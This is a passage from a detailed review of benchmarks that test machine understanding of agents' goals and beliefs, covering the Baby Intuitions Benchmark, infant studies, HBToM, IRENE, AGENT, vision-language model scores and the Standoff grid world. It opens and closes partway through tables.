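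| Single object, several actors | 4,000 | A new actor takes over partway, with one object close by | The newcomer appears only in the test trial, and there are two objects |
| Barrier around the actor | 4,000 | The actor uses a key to free itself and then walks to the object | The barrier surrounds the object |

The preference test, for example, draws on the first two training tasks. All the training episodes have expected endings, so a network can't learn from labelled examples to tell expected endings from unexpected ones.

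According to Gandhi and colleagues, only the preference episodes require a network to use the familiarisation trials. The other 18,000 episodes contain a single object, so a network can predict where the actor will go from the current map alone. Only slightly more than a third of the training set therefore requires a network to use an actor's past behaviour, although most of the test does. The training actors were also reliably efficient, so the irrational actor is a new kind of actor, and the test pairs that include it test more than a new combination of familiar elements.

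### The 2021 baselines

Observers in the benchmark can only watch, which ruled out standard reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning (working out an actor's rewards from its behaviour), because these methods require trying out actions in the environment. The researchers built three networks modelled on ToMnet, which compute a character embedding from the familiarisation trials.

Two of the networks use behaviour cloning and predict the actor's next movement. The first, BC-MLP, picks 30 moments at random from the familiarisation trials, encodes each one separately and averages the results, so their order is lost. The second, BC-RNN, uses a recurrent network to read the frames of each trial in sequence, then averages over the eight trials. The third network, Video-RNN, is also recurrent but predicts the whole next frame of the video.

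The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the episodes and checked them on the rest. On these held-out episodes, the behaviour-cloning networks were typically off by about 3 to 4.5 pixels on a map 200 pixels wide. The test results, in percent, were much more uneven.

| Test | Video-RNN | BC-RNN | BC-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Multi-agent | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
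| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
| Efficient action: path control | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Efficient action: time control | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Efficient action: irrational actor | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| Instrumental action: no barrier | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental action: inconsequential barrier | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| Instrumental action: blocking barrier | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

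The networks did best when the current map alone was enough to determine the answer. An observer can recognize an inefficient path without knowing the actor's past, and all three networks scored above 90% on the path and time controls. No network scored meaningfully above chance on the preference and multi-agent tasks, where the answer depended on what that particular actor had done before.

### What the networks had learned instead

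In about 70% of trials in the preference task, the two recurrent networks predicted that the actor would go to the closer object. Because the designers had balanced the distances, this bias produced scores close to 50%. The networks made the same mistake in the multi-agent task.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks had trouble with the longer familiarisation trials in the test episodes. In the preference episodes used for training, the objects were right beside the actor, so each trial lasted only a few steps. A recurrent network that had learned to infer preferences from short sequences might not be able to do so from long ones. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done, for example, by adding training episodes in which an actor walks a long way to its favourite object.

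BC-MLP did use the familiarisation trials, but it learned where the actor went instead of what it went for. Its score of 26.3% means that in nearly three-quarters of the pairs, the model's surprise was higher when the actor followed its favourite object to a new place than when the actor returned to the usual place for a different object. A preference for the object and a preference for the place both fit the eight familiarisation trials, in which the two always went together. The training set favoured the object explanation, because the nearby objects changed places from trial to trial while the actor's choice stayed the same. BC-MLP had learned those episodes well, but it didn't generalise this pattern to the larger map.

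The video network often predicted that the actor would head for the object behind the walls, even though the inaccessible-goal scores, between 74% and 82%, look like partial success. A later paper, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), offers an explanation of the network's score that doesn't involve preferences. The network may have learned that actors walk to objects and that walls block them. When only one object is within reach, a walk towards it is easy to predict. When both are, the network has to divide its prediction between them, so it predicts the same walk less accurately. This gives the right answer even if the network hasn't learned which object the actor prefers.

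The instrumental-action results have a similar explanation. An observer that always expects the actor to go straight to the object would score about 100% when there is no barrier or the barrier is inconsequential. In the blocking-barrier pairs, the actor goes to the key in both endings, so the observer would find both equally surprising and score about 50%. Its average would be roughly 83%, higher than those of the three networks (79.9%, 77.9% and 67.0%). An average near 80% is therefore no evidence that a network has learned what the key is for. The training data help to explain why the networks learned to expect the actor to go straight to the object. The barrier surrounded the actor, so its trip to the key was short, and most of the remaining frames showed the barrier disappearing or the actor walking to the object.

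New shapes made less difference than new combinations. With actors and objects that hadn't appeared in training, the video network scored 98.5% on path control, almost the same as before, and 47.4% on preference. Its largest drop was on inaccessible goals, from 74.0% to 61.7%. On three-dimensional versions of the videos, its path-control score fell to 66.3%, probably because a network that predicts pixels has difficulty with depth.

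Behaviour cloning also did better on AGENT, a similar benchmark from the same year with less difference between its training and test scenes. This supports the view that recombination is the main difficulty, although the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

When Stojnić and colleagues later retrained the networks, with five runs of each design, BC-RNN did about ten times worse than BC-MLP on the preference episodes in the training set. In 2021 the two had done equally well on them. At least in the later runs, then, BC-RNN may have failed the preference test because it had never properly learned about preferences, rather than because it couldn't combine them with navigation.

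### Testing 11-month-olds on the same videos

The researchers checked the benchmark's answer key against real babies by showing the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Each baby watched the eight familiarisation trials and then both endings, while the caretaker kept their eyes closed. An experimenter who didn't know which ending was on the screen recorded how long the baby looked. Each video stayed frozen on its last frame until the baby looked away for two seconds in a row or a minute had passed. Researchers usually interpret longer looking as surprise, though Gandhi and colleagues note that this is disputed, since infants sometimes look longer at things because they are familiar.

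The first experiment tested 26 infants on two tasks, with 24 infants in each. These were the preference task, which the 2023 paper calls the goal-directed task, and the efficient-agent task, in which an actor that used to walk around a wall no longer needs to. Gandhi and colleagues report in an early account of this experiment that infants looked at the expected ending of the preference task for 5.3 seconds on average and at the unexpected one for 8.5 seconds. In the efficient-agent task, the averages were 8.0 and 12.5 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .040 and p = .016), meaning that differences this large would be rare if the endings had no effect on looking.

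But the inefficient path also took longer to watch, which alone could have increased looking times in the efficiency task. When the researchers counted only the time after the action had stopped, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, and no longer significant in either task. This measure, though, misses any surprise the babies showed while the actor was still moving.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave both endings of the efficiency task the same length, registered their analysis in advance and added the remaining tasks. They tested 58 infants and stopped once 32 had completed all six tasks. (There are six because the irrational actor, here called the inefficient agent, now had a task of its own.)

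| Task | Infants | Longer looking at the unexpected ending? | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed (preference) | 48 | Yes | .049 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | No; slightly longer at the expected one | .071 |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | No difference | .891 |
| Efficient agent | 47 | Yes | .008 |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | No significant difference | .119 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | No difference | .853 |

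The efficiency result is the more secure of the two successes because it became stronger once the endings had the same length. The goal-directed result only just reached significance, and one such result in six tasks could easily be luck. Luck is less likely, though, because the first experiment found the same effect in a separate group of infants, and the result agrees with Woodward's study and several others.

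Stojnić and colleagues offer possible reasons for the other results. In the multi-agent task, the newcomer appeared only in the expected ending, so babies may have looked longer at that ending just because it showed something new. Earlier studies that found the expected effect had shown the new person in both endings. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls had moved between familiarisation and test, so infants may have taken the new layout for a different place where the actor's old preference needn't apply. Infants had also never handled anything like the key and lock. In earlier studies, babies who understood that an action was a means to an end had either seen a familiar action, such as pulling a cloth to bring a toy closer, or first tried out the new tool themselves.

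These explanations are plausible but untested. 11-month-olds may be able to make these inferences even though the videos didn't reveal them.

### Comparing the networks with the infants

The researchers compared the infants' looking times with the networks' prediction errors on a common scale. The clearest contrast was in the goal-directed task, where infants expected the actor to go to the same object, BC-MLP predicted it would go to the same place, and the two recurrent networks did not consistently predict either. In the efficient-agent task, the networks resembled the infants but showed a stronger effect.

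The researchers also calculated how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' pattern across all six tasks. The distances were 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. An imaginary observer that is always equally surprised by both endings had a distance of 0.143, which is closer to the infants' pattern than any of the networks.

That comparison is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. Infants' looking times vary a great deal, so their average differences were small in every task, and an observer that shows no difference at all will automatically come close to matching them. A network that confidently and correctly predicts efficient paths ends up further from the infants' results than one that shows no difference. The researchers hadn't planned this calculation in advance, and comparing individual tasks is more informative.

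### How infant-like the answer key is

The infant data support describing a high score as infant-level understanding only for the preference task and the ordinary efficiency pairs. On the multi-agent, inaccessible-goal and instrumental-action tasks, a network's correct answers match the designers' expectations and the findings of earlier research that used other displays, but not what infants did when they watched these videos.

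The benchmark's expected answers can still be sound, since a newcomer's preferences are unknown and fetching a key is pointless when nothing blocks the way. A network that scores 50% on the multi-agent task has failed to connect preferences with particular agents, whatever infants do. But that score isn't evidence of a gap between machines and infants, because the infants didn't show the expected effect either. Gandhi and colleagues had already pointed out that infants have no equivalent of a 100% score. Infant studies measure whether a group looks longer on average at one ending, not how often a typical baby would be right. Some of the tasks also deliberately went beyond established findings, to suggest new experiments with infants.

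The irrational actor raises a harder problem because the answer key may not match infants' expectations. The key is based on the assumption that an observer who has watched an actor wander will expect nothing in particular from it. Earlier infant studies have had mixed results on this, and some found that babies expect efficient movement even from an actor that used to wander, if a new obstacle appears at test. Stojnić and colleagues interpret their own results similarly and conclude that infants expect efficiency by default. If so, Video-RNN's 50.1% on these pairs, which the 2021 paper treated as a failure to tell the two actors apart, could be closer to infants' expectations than BC-MLP's 73.8%.

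But the evidence for this default is thin. Infants did not look significantly longer when the inefficient agent took another detour. The argument relies on finding no significant difference between this response and their response to the efficient agent, and with fewer than 50 infants per task, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The two papers also describe the networks differently. The 2021 paper criticizes them for expecting efficiency from irrational actors, while the 2023 paper says they expected it only from actors that had been efficient before. These statements rest on different tests. The 2021 pairs compared two actors taking an inefficient path, while the 2023 pairs compared an efficient and an inefficient path taken by one actor.

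### What infants know before the experiment

The comparison is arguably unfair. The 11-month-olds had spent almost a year watching people reach for things, walk around furniture and open doors before seeing the first video, while the networks learned only from 28,000 episodes of moving shapes. Infants may do better on the preference task because they learn in a better way, were born with certain abilities, or simply have more relevant experience, and the benchmark results don't show which.

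The researchers largely accept this objection. Gandhi and colleagues describe the training set as a generous substitute for the few minutes in which babies get used to the videos, not for a baby's first year. They allow any amount of extra training or built-in knowledge. They also point out that infants probably need only eight videos to apply what they know to this unfamiliar medium, whereas the networks had thousands. In a follow-up from the same university, *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that infants bring knowledge to the lab, while deep learning systems start with few built-in assumptions. They consider their larger training set a reasonable basis for comparison and encourage others to add more data, but concede that passive, artificial videos can't match the rich,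 interactive experience that infants learn from.

This reply is fair, but it limits what the 2021 results can show. They still show that three networks based on ToMnet's design could predict the training episodes accurately without learning to follow an actor's preference across a map. But they can't establish that infants learn better than neural networks from the same experience, because the infants and the networks had different experience.

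Later scores suggest that this was a limit of those networks and their training. Li and colleagues report 73.7% on the preference task for a newer type of neural network that also trained on their additional episodes. They list 99.7% for the model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), whose designers hand-coded much of the relevant knowledge.

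## Attempts to solve the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

After 2021, researchers tried to solve the benchmark in two ways. One group, mostly at MIT, wrote assumptions about actors into a Bayesian model called HBToM, which needs almost no training. Others trained newer kinds of neural network on the benchmark's own episodes. HBToM gets nearly every pair of endings right. The networks beat the 2021 baselines on some tasks and did worse on others, and their strengths differed.

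### HBToM: assumptions written in by hand

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* presents hierarchically Bayesian theory of mind (HBToM) as an extension of inverse planning. In basic inverse planning, a person has to supply the prior over goals and the value of β, which sets how reliably the actor picks the best action. HBToM estimates both from the familiarisation trials, separately for each actor.

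It assumes that each actor has a fixed probability of choosing each object. Before the first trial, every possible set of these probabilities is equally likely, which statisticians call a flat Dirichlet prior. If there are two objects and the actor has taken the heart in n of N trials, the probability that it will go for the heart next is

(1 + n) / (2 + N)

After eight hearts in eight trials, this comes to 9/10.

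The actor's efficiency, β, can take five values from 0.2 to 0.8, and the prior mildly favours efficient actors. In a corridor, the odds that an actor steps towards its goal rather than away from it are about 1.5 to 1 when β = 0.2 and about 5 to 1 when β = 0.8.

At the start of each trial, HBToM removes any object that the actor can't reach and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. For each remaining object, a search algorithm finds the shortest route from the cells the actor visits, counting a straight step as 1 and a diagonal step as √2. The hand-written rules also cover keys and locks, so when a barrier blocks the object, the shortest plan includes fetching the key. The softmax rule turns these lengths into action probabilities, and Bayes' rule uses the actor's moves to update the estimates of its goal and β.

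HBToM then judges how plausible the test ending is, using three measures of surprise. The first two are how far the probabilities of the goals and of the values of β shift during the trial. The third is how improbable the least likely observation was, compared with the trial's first frame. A logistic function converts each measure into a number between 0 and 1, and the product of the three is the plausibility score. An ending that is very surprising by any one measure therefore gets a low score.

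For a shift of x in the goal probabilities, the fitted function is

plausibility = 1 / (1 + exp(11.81x − 5.96))

(The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, which would make surprising endings plausible.) In the preference task, the heart has a probability of 0.9 at the start of the test trial. If the actor goes to the heart, the probability rises to almost 1, a shift of 0.1, and the goal part of the score is about 0.99. If the actor goes to the clover, the shift is 0.9 and the goal part is about 0.01.

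The same calculation also covers the multi-agent task. HBToM has no data on a newcomer's preferences, so each object starts with a probability of 0.5, and the shift is 0.5 whichever one the newcomer takes. This is more surprising than the original actor returning to the heart and less surprising than that actor switching to the clover, which matches the answer key. When walls enclose the heart, the clover already has a probability of 1, so a walk to the clover causes no shift. If an actor wandered through all eight familiarisation trials, its estimated β is already low, and another detour hardly changes it.

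HBToM scored 99.7% on preference, 99.2% on multi-agent, 99.7% on inaccessible goals, 96.0% on efficient action and 98.5% on instrumental action. Its lowest subtask score was 94.9%, on path control, where the 2021 video network had reached 99.2%. The benchmark's actors move continuously, and HBToM rounds their movements to a grid, which may account for some of the errors. The designers expected that no single measure of surprise would be enough, but they left it to later work to test this by removing the measures one at a time.

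### The video transformer

Alice Hein and Klaus Diepold, of the Technical University of Munich, won a 2022 competition on the benchmark with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer computes how strongly each part of its input should influence every other part, an operation called attention. Attention seems well suited to relating an actor to the objects around it. *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) explains that the difficulty is the amount of computation, because attention compares all pairs of parts and the videos can last up to two minutes.

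The network relies on how little moves in these videos. It divides each frame into a 21 × 21 array of patches and, when it summarises past frames, keeps only the three patches that changed most since the previous frame. It first relates the start of the test trial to the familiarisation trials, then processes the test trial step by step. It predicts both the actor's next position and the whole next frame. Predicting the whole frame is meant to make the network use the actor's identity, which transformers tend to ignore unless training encourages them to use it. The network has about 770,000 adjustable weights, fewer than either behaviour-cloning baseline, so its gains don't come from size.

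The network's largest gain was on preference, where it scored 80.8% and no 2021 network had reached 50%. It was still at chance on the multi-agent task, with 49.2%. On the pairs with an irrational actor it scored 34.1%, so in about two-thirds of them its error was larger for the actor that had always wandered. Hein and Diepold think this is because no actor wandered in training, which makes the network's predictions for such an actor less certain.

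A longer account, *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (2023), examines how the network reached its answers. On the preference task, the network did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with all eight. Deleting patches one at a time showed that the most important patch came from the last two frames of the familiarisation trial in 52.6% of cases. A rule such as "the actor goes back to the object it last touched" would fit both findings. It would also give the right answer throughout the preference task, because each actor chooses the same object in every familiarisation trial. A test in which the actor picked the heart seven times and then the clover once would separate this rule from a preference.

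The network took a clearer shortcut with the key and barrier, apparently learning when they disappear instead of what makes them disappear. In training, the key always lies right beside the actor, and the barrier is always gone by the time the actor reaches its object. At test, the network often predicted that the key would vanish on the first step, before the actor had collected it. In 47% of cases, its prediction for the actor's first step included the key's position, although the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would disappear near the end of the episode even though nobody had used the key.

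Scores on this task also depend heavily on how the researchers measure surprise. The transformer gets 64.2% of the blocking-barrier pairs right when they use its largest single error, as the 2021 baselines did, and 82.1% when they use its average error over the trial.

### IRENE: a network that reads the scene as a graph

*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduces IRENE, a network that uses the data file that comes with each video instead of the video itself. It turns every frame into a graph in which each actor, object and wall is a node with a type, position, colour and shape. The connections between nodes record spatial relations, such as one thing being directly next to another or somewhere to its left. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node using the nodes connected to it. A transformer then summarises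 each familiarisation trial, and IRENE predicts the actor's next position from the current graph and the average of the eight summaries.

IRENE's best and worst tasks were the reverse of those for Hein and Diepold's network. The table gives percentage scores and includes the transformer that Li and colleagues trained on additional episodes.

| Test | HBToM | Hein and Diepold | IRENE | Li and colleagues |
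|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 73.7 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| Efficient action: path control | 94.9 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| Efficient action: time control | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Efficient action: irrational actor | 96.6 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Instrumental action: no barrier | 98.8 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 97.9 |
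| Instrumental action: inconsequential barrier | 97.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Instrumental action: blocking barrier | 99.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 21.4 |

Every trained network is at or below chance on at least one test. Li and colleagues' network has the lowest score in the table, 21.4% on blocking barriers. They found that it used a version of the shortcut Hein and Diepold had found. It predicted that the barrier would fade after a certain number of frames, but at test the actor has further to walk to the key.

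Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE can link preferences to particular actors because it scored 74.9% on the multi-agent task. (A second table in their paper gives 79.4%.) I would be cautious about that conclusion.

 

However, an observer can't link a preference to an actor without first working out the preference, and IRENE is at chance on the preference task. Only the preference task keeps the favourite object in roughly the same place during familiarisation, so a network might work out preferences in the multi-agent task and still fail the preference task. Results from a variant of IRENE make this less likely. When Bortoletto and colleagues kept only the relations between adjacent things, the multi-agent score rose to 98.2%, while the preference score stayed at 49.8% and the inaccessible-goal score fell to 41.1%. The multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks have the same familiarisation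 trials, so a network that had worked out the actor's preference in one should have been able to use it in the other.

Hein and Diepold describe the multi-agent pairs as ones in which both actors walk to the object that the original actor had passed over. If most pairs have this form, an observer can score well simply by making smaller errors for newcomers than for familiar actors, whatever either of them prefers. Separate scores for the pairs in which both actors walk to the preferred object would show whether an observer relies on this shortcut.

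In another variant of IRENE, which used an older recurrent network in place of the transformer, the multi-agent and irrational-actor scores fell to about 50%, while the other scores barely changed.

### Removing training tasks

The benchmark's designers intended models to combine what they learn from its four training tasks. Bortoletto and colleagues were the first to test whether a network does this, by retraining IRENE on every possible subset of the tasks.

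The preference score stayed between about 46% and 50% whichever training episodes were removed, even the 10,000 about preferences. The multi-agent score was above 70% only when training included both the preference episodes and the episodes with several actors, which seems to be the kind of combination the designers had in mind. Training on those two tasks alone gave about 81%, but adding the barrier episodes lowered the score to about 51%. Adding the single-object episodes as well raised it to 74.9%. The paper does not explain this pattern.

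The instrumental-action results are easier to explain. IRENE's best average on this task, about 87%, came from training only on the single-object episodes, which contain no keys or removable barriers. With all four training tasks, it averaged 71.5%. A model that always expects the agent to walk straight to its goal would score about 83%, so a network can do well here because it never learned about keys. Bortoletto and colleagues make the same point about the high scores of competing models on the pairs where the barrier is missing or irrelevant.

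They conclude that IRENE works best when trained on all the training tasks, and training on only some of them did usually lower its scores, sometimes severely. Training only on the preference episodes, in which actors hardly move, cut the efficient-action average from 94.7% to about 56%. But leaving out only the barrier episodes slightly raised the average over the five tasks, from 75.1% to 75.4%.

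### Is HBToM a fair comparison?

Bortoletto and colleagues left HBToM out of their results table. They object that it makes strong assumptions and defines surprise in its own way, with classifiers tuned on synthetic episodes that resemble the test. Hein and Diepold included it but warned that its designers had engineered it for tasks like these and that it needs the scene as symbols instead of pixels.

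Symbolic input can't explain much of the gap, because IRENE reads the same data files and still scores 48.5% on preference. A version of HBToM that extracts the symbols from 3D scenes also reportedly did about as well.

The 220 synthetic episodes are an advantage in principle because they include implausible endings, which the benchmark's training set lacks. But the designers used them to fit only four numbers, a weight and an offset for each of the first two measures of surprise, and set the two numbers for the third by hand. A logistic function rescales values without changing their order. In the preference task, a goal shift of 0.9 is therefore rated less plausible than one of 0.1 with any sensible weight, unless the other two measures strongly favor the opposite ranking. The tuning matters more when the measures disagree, and nobody has published scores without it.

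HBToM's hand-written rules matter most in interpreting its results. Its 98.5% on instrumental action is not evidence that it learned what a key does, because its designers built that in. They also built in the assumptions that actors want objects, that each actor has its own preferences and that walls put some goals out of reach. These rules cover most of what the benchmark tests. Li and colleagues object that such models do well on synthetic benchmarks built on similar assumptions, but may do badly in real scenes where those assumptions fail. For example, BC-MLP, the 2021 network that predicted actors would return to the same place, would be right about an actor that really did prefer a place, but HBToM's list of possible goals does not include places.

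HBToM's designers accept that building in structure takes effort, and more of it as the world becomes more realistic. They argue that, in return, the model draws the right conclusions from a handful of trials, and that each of its parts corresponds to something people recognise, such as a goal or a preference. The 2021 networks, which assumed much less, failed to generalise as people do. The assumptions aren't arbitrary, since Gandhi and colleagues adapted the tasks from studies of how infants expect others to act.

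Both sides have a point, because the scores measure different things. HBToM shows that a short list of assumptions and a planner are enough to reproduce nearly all of the answer key from eight trials. The networks' scores show how much of that list a particular design learns from 28,000 episodes. Comparing 99.7% with 48.5% therefore gives little evidence about whether learning could ever produce the same assumptions.

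### AGENT: the same comparison with equal inputs

A Bayesian model and a neural network were more evenly matched on *AGENT*, the 3D benchmark (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021). Both received the same training episodes and the same exact descriptions of each scene. In the videos, an actor with a simple shape jumps, climbs or walks past walls, ramps and gaps to reach an object. Four scenarios cover preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles and the trade-off between how much an actor likes an object and how hard it is to reach. In the hidden-obstacle scenario, for example, the actor jumps behind a screen, which then falls to reveal either a wall that explains the jump or nothing that would explain it.

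Each scenario comes in several types, which makes it harder for a simple rule to succeed. The researchers used these types to control how unfamiliar the test situations were. They trained models on everything, on all but one type within a scenario, or on all but one whole scenario. When they left out a type or scenario, they tested the models on it. They also tried training on a single type or a single scenario.

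The Bayesian model, BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, with blocks for obstacles and balls for everything else. It tries different values for physical quantities such as gravity and friction, how much the actor likes each object, and how much effort the actor's movements take. For each set of values, a planner computes the path the actor should take. The model gives more weight to values whose planned paths are close to the actor's real paths, first in training and then in the familiarisation videos. Its surprise score for a test video is the expected distance between the planned path and the real one. The network, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet that represents the scene as a graph.

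| Training set | ToMnet-G (%) | BIPaCK (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All types of trial | 90 | 96 |
| One type left out | 65 | 94 |
| One scenario left out | 71 | 94 |

A typical adult scored 91% on a sample of the same videos. The network therefore matched people on familiar types of trial, but its score fell by about 20 points or more on unfamiliar types, while BIPaCK's fell by two points.

The network also has a familiar weakness that is not apparent from its 90% score. In two of the four types of preference trial, a harder obstacle stands in front of the object the actor likes less, so an observer can succeed by expecting the actor to avoid it. ToMnet-G got all of these right. It scored 57% and 67% on the two types where both objects are equally hard to reach, even though it had trained on them.

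The most extreme failure was on efficient-action trials in which the surprising video shows the actor passing through a solid wall. ToMnet-G scored 100% after training on such trials, but only 5% when Shu and colleagues left them out and trained it on the other types of efficient-action trials. It had learned to predict direct paths without learning that walls are solid. When it was trained on the three other scenarios instead, it scored 85%. Overall, ToMnet-G scored higher when a whole scenario was left out of training than when one type of trial was, probably because it then trained on three scenarios instead of one.

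BIPaCK's assumptions fit its benchmark less closely than HBToM's fit its own. AGENT's videos come from hand-written movement rules and a different physics engine from the one BIPaCK uses, and BIPaCK had to estimate the physical quantities itself. It sometimes misjudged how much effort actions took, and predicted that an actor would walk around a low wall when the actor jumped over it. Still, its designers built in physics, planning and the assumption that goals are objects, and it needs an accurate 3D description that a camera wouldn't supply. Equal inputs make this a fairer test of the two designs, but one still starts with more built-in knowledge than the other.

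Other researchers have had trouble using AGENT. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on it, but the benchmark came without code for its models, and they tried and failed to rebuild the method from the paper. As far as they knew in 2024, nobody else had published results on AGENT.

### Vision-language models and a related test

No scores from 2025 or 2026 seem to have appeared for either benchmark, nor any scores for vision-language models, which are large pretrained models that take in images or video as well as text. The closest substitute is a version of Woodward's experiment with the ball and the bear. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) showed it to 200 adults and, in a revised version of the paper, to eight vision-language models.

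In half of the 200 videos, a person or animal moves to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum knocks something lifeless, such as a ball, towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. A person or animal should go to the same object in its new place, while a lifeless thing should end up on the same side as before. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for adults and for the newer model from each of the four companies.

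| Viewer | Person or animal | Lifeless thing |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |

The two columns have to be read together, because a model can score well in one by favouring the same answer for both kinds of actor. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly chose the old location for both, so it scored very high in one column and poorly in the other. GPT-5.2 tended to choose the object for both. Only Qwen 3.5 Plus scored above 80% in both columns, and its lead over the adults was not statistically significant. The four older models scored between 35% and 60% in every condition, so progress between versions was fast, and newer models have come out since.

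These results don't transfer directly to the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The test's actors are recognisable girls, dogs and balls instead of plain shapes, each viewer sees only one earlier choice, and Woodward's experiment may have been in the models' training data. But unlike the benchmark, the test includes an actor for which returning to the same place is the right prediction.

Treger and Ullman also compared two ways of training large pretrained models on similar scenes. Both networks saw short sequences in which living actors first moved by themselves and lifeless ones stayed still. One network first learned to tell the two kinds apart by this movement, then learned to predict where an actor would go. It was almost perfect after 320 examples of the first task and 640 of the second. The other network learned to predict directly from the whole sequence, and reached about 60% with 640 examples,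 74% with twice as many and 85% with the largest set. The first network's training falls between building in a planner and learning everything at once, because the network had no planner and no rules about preferences, but the researchers chose the concept it learned first and supplied the labels for it.

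## Standoff: inferring what a rival has seen

In Standoff, a grid world from Vanderbilt University, a player's main task is to work out what a rival believes. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark never requires this of an observer, because its actors can see the whole map. A Standoff player competes for food with a stronger rival and does best by predicting which box the rival will choose, which depends on what the rival has seen. The set-up comes from competitive feeding experiments on chimpanzees. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks that psychologists have used to study social skills in people and animals, and uses competitive feeding as a detailed example of how to turn such a task into a test for AI.

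### The chimpanzee experiments

When two chimpanzees can reach the same food, the dominant one usually gets it. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, put a dominant and a subordinate animal on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Sometimes only the subordinate could see one of the pieces, and it often got that piece. In some experiments the subordinate had a small head start, so it had to choose before it could see where the dominant was going.

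*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) tested whether subordinates also remember what a dominant has seen. An experimenter hid fruit behind one of two cloth bags, always on the subordinate's side, while the subordinate watched. The dominant either watched too, missed the hiding, or saw the hiding but missed a later move to the other bag, which the subordinate also saw. The scene looked the same in all conditions by the time the subordinate chose, and the dominant's door stayed closed until the subordinate had set off.

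The nine subordinates got significantly more of the food when the dominant hadn't seen it being hidden or moved. Their behaviour didn't change detectably over four sessions, so they probably weren't using a rule learned during the experiment. In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched the food being hidden with one that hadn't. Subordinates got more of the food in those trials, which suggests that they keep track of which individual has seen what.

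A third experiment, with two pieces of food, gave no clear result. The dominant had seen where only one piece ended up, but subordinates did not significantly prefer the other. Perhaps they couldn't keep track of what another animal knew about two things at once. But the dominants had also changed tactics. In 34% of trials they followed the subordinate to whichever bag it approached, so what they knew made no difference in those trials.

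Even the successful experiments don't show that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. A subordinate only needs to register that the dominant hasn't seen the food in its current place, which is true whether the dominant is ignorant or mistaken. Hare and colleagues are also cautious, suggesting that chimpanzees may use a "rewind strategy", in which they recall the hiding and act as if the competitor were watching it now.

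### How Standoff works

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) places the player and a rival on opposite sides of an 8 × 8 grid, with five boxes between them. A large treat and a small treat go into boxes one after the other, and may then move to other boxes or swap places. Each treat is visible only briefly during these events. At times an opaque wall, which the player can see, blocks the rival's view. Both then head for a box. The rival is closer to the boxes, so it gets there first if both choose the same one.

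The rival follows fixed rules. It goes to the box where it believes the large treat is. If it doesn't know of a large treat, it goes for the small one, and if it knows of neither, it goes to the closest box. The player should take the best treat that the rival isn't heading for.

| What the rival believes | Where it goes | The player's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the large treat | To the large treat | Small treat |
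| Wrong about the large treat | To a box without the large treat | Large treat |
| Unaware of the large treat, right about the small one | To the small treat | Large treat |
| Unaware of the large treat, wrong about the small one | To a box without the small treat | Large treat, unless it happens to be in that box |
| Unaware of both | To the closest box | Large treat, unless it happens to be in that box |

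The fourth row contains the trickiest trials. Suppose the large treat goes into a box while the wall blocks the rival's view. The wall opens, and the rival sees the small treat go into another box. The wall closes again and the treats trade places. The rival goes to the box where it saw the small treat. That box now holds the large treat, so the player should settle for the small one, even though the rival doesn't know the large one exists.

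### What the 2024 networks learned

The designers combined these events in 296 orders and varied the boxes and the timing to produce 47,040 trials. They sorted the trials by whether the rival was right about each treat, wrong about it or unaware of it. That gives nine kinds of trial with a rival, and nine matching kinds in which the same events happen without one.

They tested a small convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network for sequences of images, which had no special parts for representing beliefs. It received five frames and had to pick one of the five boxes, so guessing would score 20%. (In earlier attempts with reinforcement learning, Michelson (2023), in *Theory of Mind*, found that standard agents learned to navigate but were inconsistent on the tasks that measure theory of mind.)

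| Training set | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full, rival present | Every sequence, with a rival | All trials without a rival |
| Full, rival absent | Every sequence, without a rival | All trials with a rival |
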